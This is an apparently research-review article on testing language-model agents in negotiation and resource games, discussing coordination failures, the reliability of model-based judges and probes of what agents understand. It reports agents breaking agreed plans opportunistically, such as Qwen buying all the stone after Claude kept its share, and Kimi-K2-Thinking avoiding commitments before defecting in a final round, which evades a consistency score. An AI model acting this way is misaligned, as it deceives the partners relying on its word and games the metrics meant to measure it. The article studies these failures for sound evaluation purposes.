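| Stone bought by A and B | A earns | B earns | Pair earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 and 0 | 27 | 2 | 29 |
| 6 and 4 | 18 | 9 | 27 |
| 5 and 5 | 9 | 13 | 22 |
| 10 and 4 (void) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An agent instructed to maximise its own total has good reason to refuse the best joint plan if that plan gives it 2 points. It might accept if it trusted its partner to swap places in the next round, but sustained turn-taking occurred in only 2.2% of the games with fixed projects. Two agents could therefore well settle on 6 and 4 points even if they understood each other perfectly. Compatible goals give a cleaner test of understanding because neither agent has to give anything up. Pairs that talked still missed the best result in 30% of rounds with compatible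 goals.

### Four ways to miss a good deal

The researchers describe four kinds of failure, beginning with the lack of a shared history. When they erased one agent's memory after each round, Qwen pairs reached the best joint result 7.7 percentage points less often, and GPT-5 mini pairs 6.3 points less often. Claude pairs did slightly better. One first-round transcript shows what new partners have to sort out. Both agents had a private project labelled "project_c". One said project_c needed stone, and the other insisted it needed gold. Each was right about its own project, took the other's description for a mistake, and never discovered they were discussing different projects.

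A shared history can also keep a pair on an early plan, which the researchers call stubborn anchoring. When the projects stayed the same, pairs repeated their purchases exactly 55.1% of the time after a valid round and 0.6% of the time after a void one. They also repeated 29.2% of the valid rounds that fell short of the best result. The feedback may be partly responsible. It leaves out how much the pair could have earned, so a mediocre round looks like a success. Agents also gave in to early proposals. In one transcript, Claude worked out in its private notes that it would do better with 5 or 6 stone than with the 4 that Qwen had proposed, but accepted because Qwen seemed set on its plan.

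The third failure is splitting a resource equally without checking whether both sides can use it. In one game with the stone projects, A proposed taking 6 stone and leaving B 4, and B proposed the reverse. They settled on 5 each, which both found reasonable. Either proposal would have let the pair earn 27 points, but the compromise was worth 22. The agents bought equal amounts in 12.5% of rounds, and about half of those rounds were optimal, so an equal split alone doesn't indicate failure.

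In the fourth kind, which the researchers call a failure of referential binding, an agent agrees to quantities but doesn't apply them when it buys. Claude accepted Qwen's plan and confirmed that Qwen would take 6 stone and Claude would take 4, for a total of exactly 10. Claude then bought its 4. Qwen recalculated, noticed that 9 stone would earn it 27 points, and bought all 10, writing in its notes that Claude could still get its stone. Qwen announced the change only after Claude had made its purchase.

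In another game, an agent proposed that it take 8 wood and its partner 2. The partner agreed and bought 2. The proposer then recalculated its purchase from scratch and bought 10.

Neither breach could have benefited the agent that committed it if its partner kept its word. With Claude buying 4 stone, Qwen's best choice was 6, because buying more would have voided the round. Qwen's promise was therefore self-committing in Farrell and Rabin's sense, and a self-interested agent that remembered the agreement and expected its partner to keep it would have kept it too. However, an agent can gain by breaking its word if it buys something its partner has left unclaimed. A tester should count such breaches separately, since they are better evidence of opportunism than of confusion.

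Across all the games, the researchers had a language model mark each round in which an agent announced a specific plan and then did something else without warning. It marked 17.1% of all rounds, 41.7% of void rounds and 7.4% of rounds with the best joint result, so even the best joint result doesn't prove that both agents did what they said.

### When both agents can see the projects

Yao and colleagues tested whether the agents failed because they knew too little about each other. In 120 games between Qwen and GPT-5 mini, they showed both agents the full list of projects before the agents talked.

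| | Private projects | Visible projects |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 79.6% | 85.3% |
| Void rounds | 12.3% | 8.1% |
| Rounds with the best joint result | 52.9% | 50.0% |
| Equal splits that fell short | 5.0% | 1.7% |
| Suboptimal plans repeated unchanged | 23.1% | 46.7% |
| Agents disagreed about the facts of the game | 37.5% | 1.0% |
| An agent broke its stated plan | 14.8% | 13.8% |

Disagreements about the facts nearly disappeared, but agents kept breaking plans. This is good evidence that most broken plans had some cause other than not knowing the partner's projects. It is weaker evidence that a lack of information no longer held the pairs back. In a small variant of 12 games that also revealed each agent's reward function, pairs reached the best joint result in 64.6% of rounds, compared with 50.0% in the main test. Agents who saw only the projects may therefore have lacked some of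 the information they needed.

In 20 games between Qwen and Claude under strong conflict, telling agents to reason about their partner's goals lowered the share of best joint results from 20.7% to 16.3%, while telling them to disclose their projects raised it to 28.8%. These differences are only suggestive because there were so few games.

### How far to trust labels made by a model

Several of these figures depend on a language model judge, which has to infer from the transcripts what an agent committed itself to, whereas the Diplomacy players marked their own lies. The researchers checked the judges against human annotations of 40 rounds. They report Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if two raters agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 if they always agree. The number of rounds that both raters marked can be calculated from the kappa and the two totals.

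| Label | Marked by people | Marked by the judge | Marked by both | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent broke its stated plan | 8 | 9 | 6 | 0.63 |
| Agents disagreed about the facts | 16 | 15 | 11 | 0.53 |
| An agent retreated from a better plan | 17 | 19 | 15 | 0.70 |
| Agents repaired a misunderstanding | 6 | 16 | 5 | 0.30 |
| Threatening language | 2 | 3 | 2 | 0.79 |

The counts are more informative than the kappas, the highest of which is based on only two threats. The judge found six of the eight broken plans, and people had not marked three of the nine it reported. That is good enough for comparing conditions, but not for deciding whether a particular agent broke its word. People rejected 11 of the judge's 16 reports of repaired misunderstandings.

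The definition of a broken plan is also broad. Under the judge's instructions, "I'm leaning toward focusing on stone" counts as a commitment, though many people would say it leaves the agent free to change its mind. A tester who counted only explicit promises would probably find fewer breaches.

The judge received the agents' purchases and the round's outcome before it labelled their messages. It needs the purchases to detect a broken plan, but information that a round was void may lead it to find a misunderstanding in the conversation that it would otherwise have missed. Other labels depend on the outcome by definition. For example, the judge could report that agents had divided up the resources successfully only if their purchases respected the division, so it is unsurprising that it reported this in 43.9% of the best rounds and 1.6% of the void ones.

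*M3-BENCH* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses labels on a larger scale. Eleven models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and 50 people played its 24 mixed-motive games, which range from the prisoner's dilemma to Werewolf. Claude Opus 4.5 was also the judge and gave each message one of 15 labels: proposal to cooperate, promise, conditional offer, appeal to norms, threat, reassurance, concession, sharing of information, withholding of information, deception, accusation, defence, ultimatum, small talk, or comment on the game itself.

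Two people who applied these labels independently reached a kappa of 0.82, which suggests that trained readers can use the categories consistently. The kappa does not measure the judge's reliability, so Xie and colleagues also compared the judge with three expert raters on 200 episodes. They describe the agreement as strong but give no figure. Most disagreements were over borderline categories. Borderline cases, such as whether a message is a proposal or a promise, may be the ones that matter in a negotiation.

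The judge labels each message five times, and the most common label is used. This probably adds little, because Xie and colleagues set the judge's temperature (the setting that controls randomness) to zero, so the five labels will usually be the same. A vote also can't correct a mistake that the judge makes every time. They also rescored some episodes with a different judge, which is a better check, and their main findings didn't change.

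Giving each message a single label works poorly when a message does two things. In one of the resource games, an agent said it would buy only 6 units if its partner committed to 4, and all 10 otherwise. This is both a conditional promise and a threat. If the judge labels it a threat, the promise isn't counted, and nobody checks whether the agent kept it.

The M3-Bench judge also sees the sender's action in the same request as the message it labels. If an agent writes "I'll cooperate this round" and then defects, the judge might label the message deception, whereas it would have labeled the same words a promise if the agent had cooperated. Promises would then seem more reliable than they are, because broken ones would be counted as deception.

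M3-Bench scores the match between talk and action as

1 − (broken commitments ÷ commitments made),

and an agent that makes no commitments scores 1. This rewards evasion. In one ten-round prisoner's dilemma, Kimi-K2-Thinking cooperated for nine rounds, kept up a friendly tone without committing itself to the last round, and then defected. It may have broken no commitment at all. In another of the benchmark's examples, an agent promised in round 9 to cooperate to the end and defected in round 10. The formula can catch this breach, but the judge's separate consistency score for the message can't, because the judge sees the actions only up to round 9.

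A tester can avoid most of these problems by labelling in two passes. In the first, the judge sees only the conversation and lists every commitment, recording who made it, what it covers, the amount, any condition and any deadline. In the second, a program compares the list with the log. The report should give the number of commitments made, the number kept, the number broken and the number whose condition never arose. The judge should not be one of the models under test, and people should check at least a few dozen messages of each important type.

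Scores for communication quality need even more careful interpretation because some games reward concealment. A poker player, for example, may be right to say nothing clear about its cards. GPT-5 pro averaged 92.0 for reasoning and 66.8 for communication on the hardest group of games, which includes games of this kind. Xie and colleagues interpret this pattern as a failure to turn reasoning into effective talk, but the lower score may partly reflect good play.

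### Asking what the other side wants

Labels for what an agent said don't measure what its partner understood. In *Mind or Message?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested understanding with questions. They wrote 40 negotiation scenarios about job offers and supply contracts, each with five issues and a private table of points for each side. Both sides wanted the same outcome on one issue and could gain by trading on two others. Models from two families held 160 negotiations. The researchers then froze the transcripts and asked a reader model about one side's top priority, its full ranking of the issues, its lowest acceptable deal, and the issue on which both sides wanted the same outcome.

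The agents reached a deal in 96.2% of negotiations, but this is weak evidence that they understood each other well. Only 0.7% of the deals, or one in 154, left no way to make one side better off without hurting the other, compared with 1.1% of deals drawn at random from those that both sides would accept. The agents also missed the best outcome on the shared issue in 76.6% of deals, about as often as random deals would. Allowing the agents to misrepresent their priorities made little difference, so deception was probably not the main cause of the poor deals.

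| Reader | Named the top priority correctly |
|---|---|
| In the negotiator's place | 51.2% |
| An outsider with its own stake | 53.8% |
| An outsider with the same priorities as the side in question | 66.6% |
| An outsider with the reverse priorities | 51.6% |

Guessing among five issues gives 20% accuracy. The two sides never had the same top priority, so a negotiator that knew this could get 25% by ruling out its own. The last two rows use the same transcripts, and only the reader's private points differ. The 15-point gap suggests that the reader partly assumes others want what it wants. A comprehension score can therefore rise just because the tester chose a reader with similar preferences. Rewriting the messages in a firmer or softer tone changed accuracy by 5.3 points, and describing the partner as senior or junior made no difference.

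The 51.2% measures how intelligible the transcripts were to one reader model, which answered every question regardless of which model had negotiated. This makes it hard to interpret as a measure of the negotiators' understanding. The transcripts may also not contain the answers, since the agents had some reason not to reveal their priorities. Several strong readers, human or machine, would give a better idea of how much the transcripts reveal. As with probes, the tester also needs a control that answers the same questions without the transcript.

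Li and colleagues also asked the reader what its partner believed about the reader. The answers matched the partner's stated belief 72.5% of the time, although that belief was right only 51.2% of the time. The researchers conclude that the agents follow the conversation better than they follow the preferences behind it. But the same model had also produced the partner's stated belief from the same transcript, so it was in effect predicting its own answer. Using a different model for each agent would make the comparison more convincing.

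Predicting a partner's next move may matter more in negotiation than inferring its preferences. In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to infer its partner's preferences, act, and then predict the partner's next move. Only the accuracy of the predicted moves was related to how well the model negotiated. A tester should therefore measure preference inference and move prediction separately. *DialToM* (2026), a benchmark for conversation in general, has a similar pair of tasks. In the first, the model being tested infers a participant's mental state. In the second, it is given the mental state and chooses the continuation that fits.

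The tester could ask all these questions in the middle of a negotiation, when the answers can still explain what happens next. Being asked may change how an agent plays, as the instruction to reason about the partner perhaps did. With language models, the tester can avoid this by copying the conversation, asking the questions in the copy, and continuing the original without them. In the stone game, the tester would pause after the agreement and ask Qwen how much stone Claude had promised to buy, how much Qwen expected Claude to buy, and how much stone that would leave.

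| Answer from the copy | Purchase in the original | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Claude promised 4 and will buy 4, which leaves 6 | 6 | Qwen understood the agreement and kept it |
| Claude promised 4 and will buy 4, which leaves 6 | 10 | Qwen understood but didn't use the agreement when it bought |
| Claude promised 4 but will buy none | 10 | Qwen understood the promise but didn't believe it |
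| Claude promised to buy only wood | 10 | Qwen misread the agreement |

The cases in the last three rows all end in the same void round, and a judge given only the messages and the purchases could label all three the same. The tester should ask several copies of the agent the same question, since a single answer may not be typical. People can't be copied, so a tester has to question some and not others, then check whether the two groups play differently.

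Stronger models have come out since those tested in the resource game and M3-Bench, and they may keep agreements better. In the six negotiation and scheduling tasks that Hua and colleagues used, GPT-5.5 averaged 0.708 and GPT-5.2 averaged 0.613. But these scores measure how well a model does for the side it represents, and a model could raise them by understanding its partner better or by exploiting that partner.
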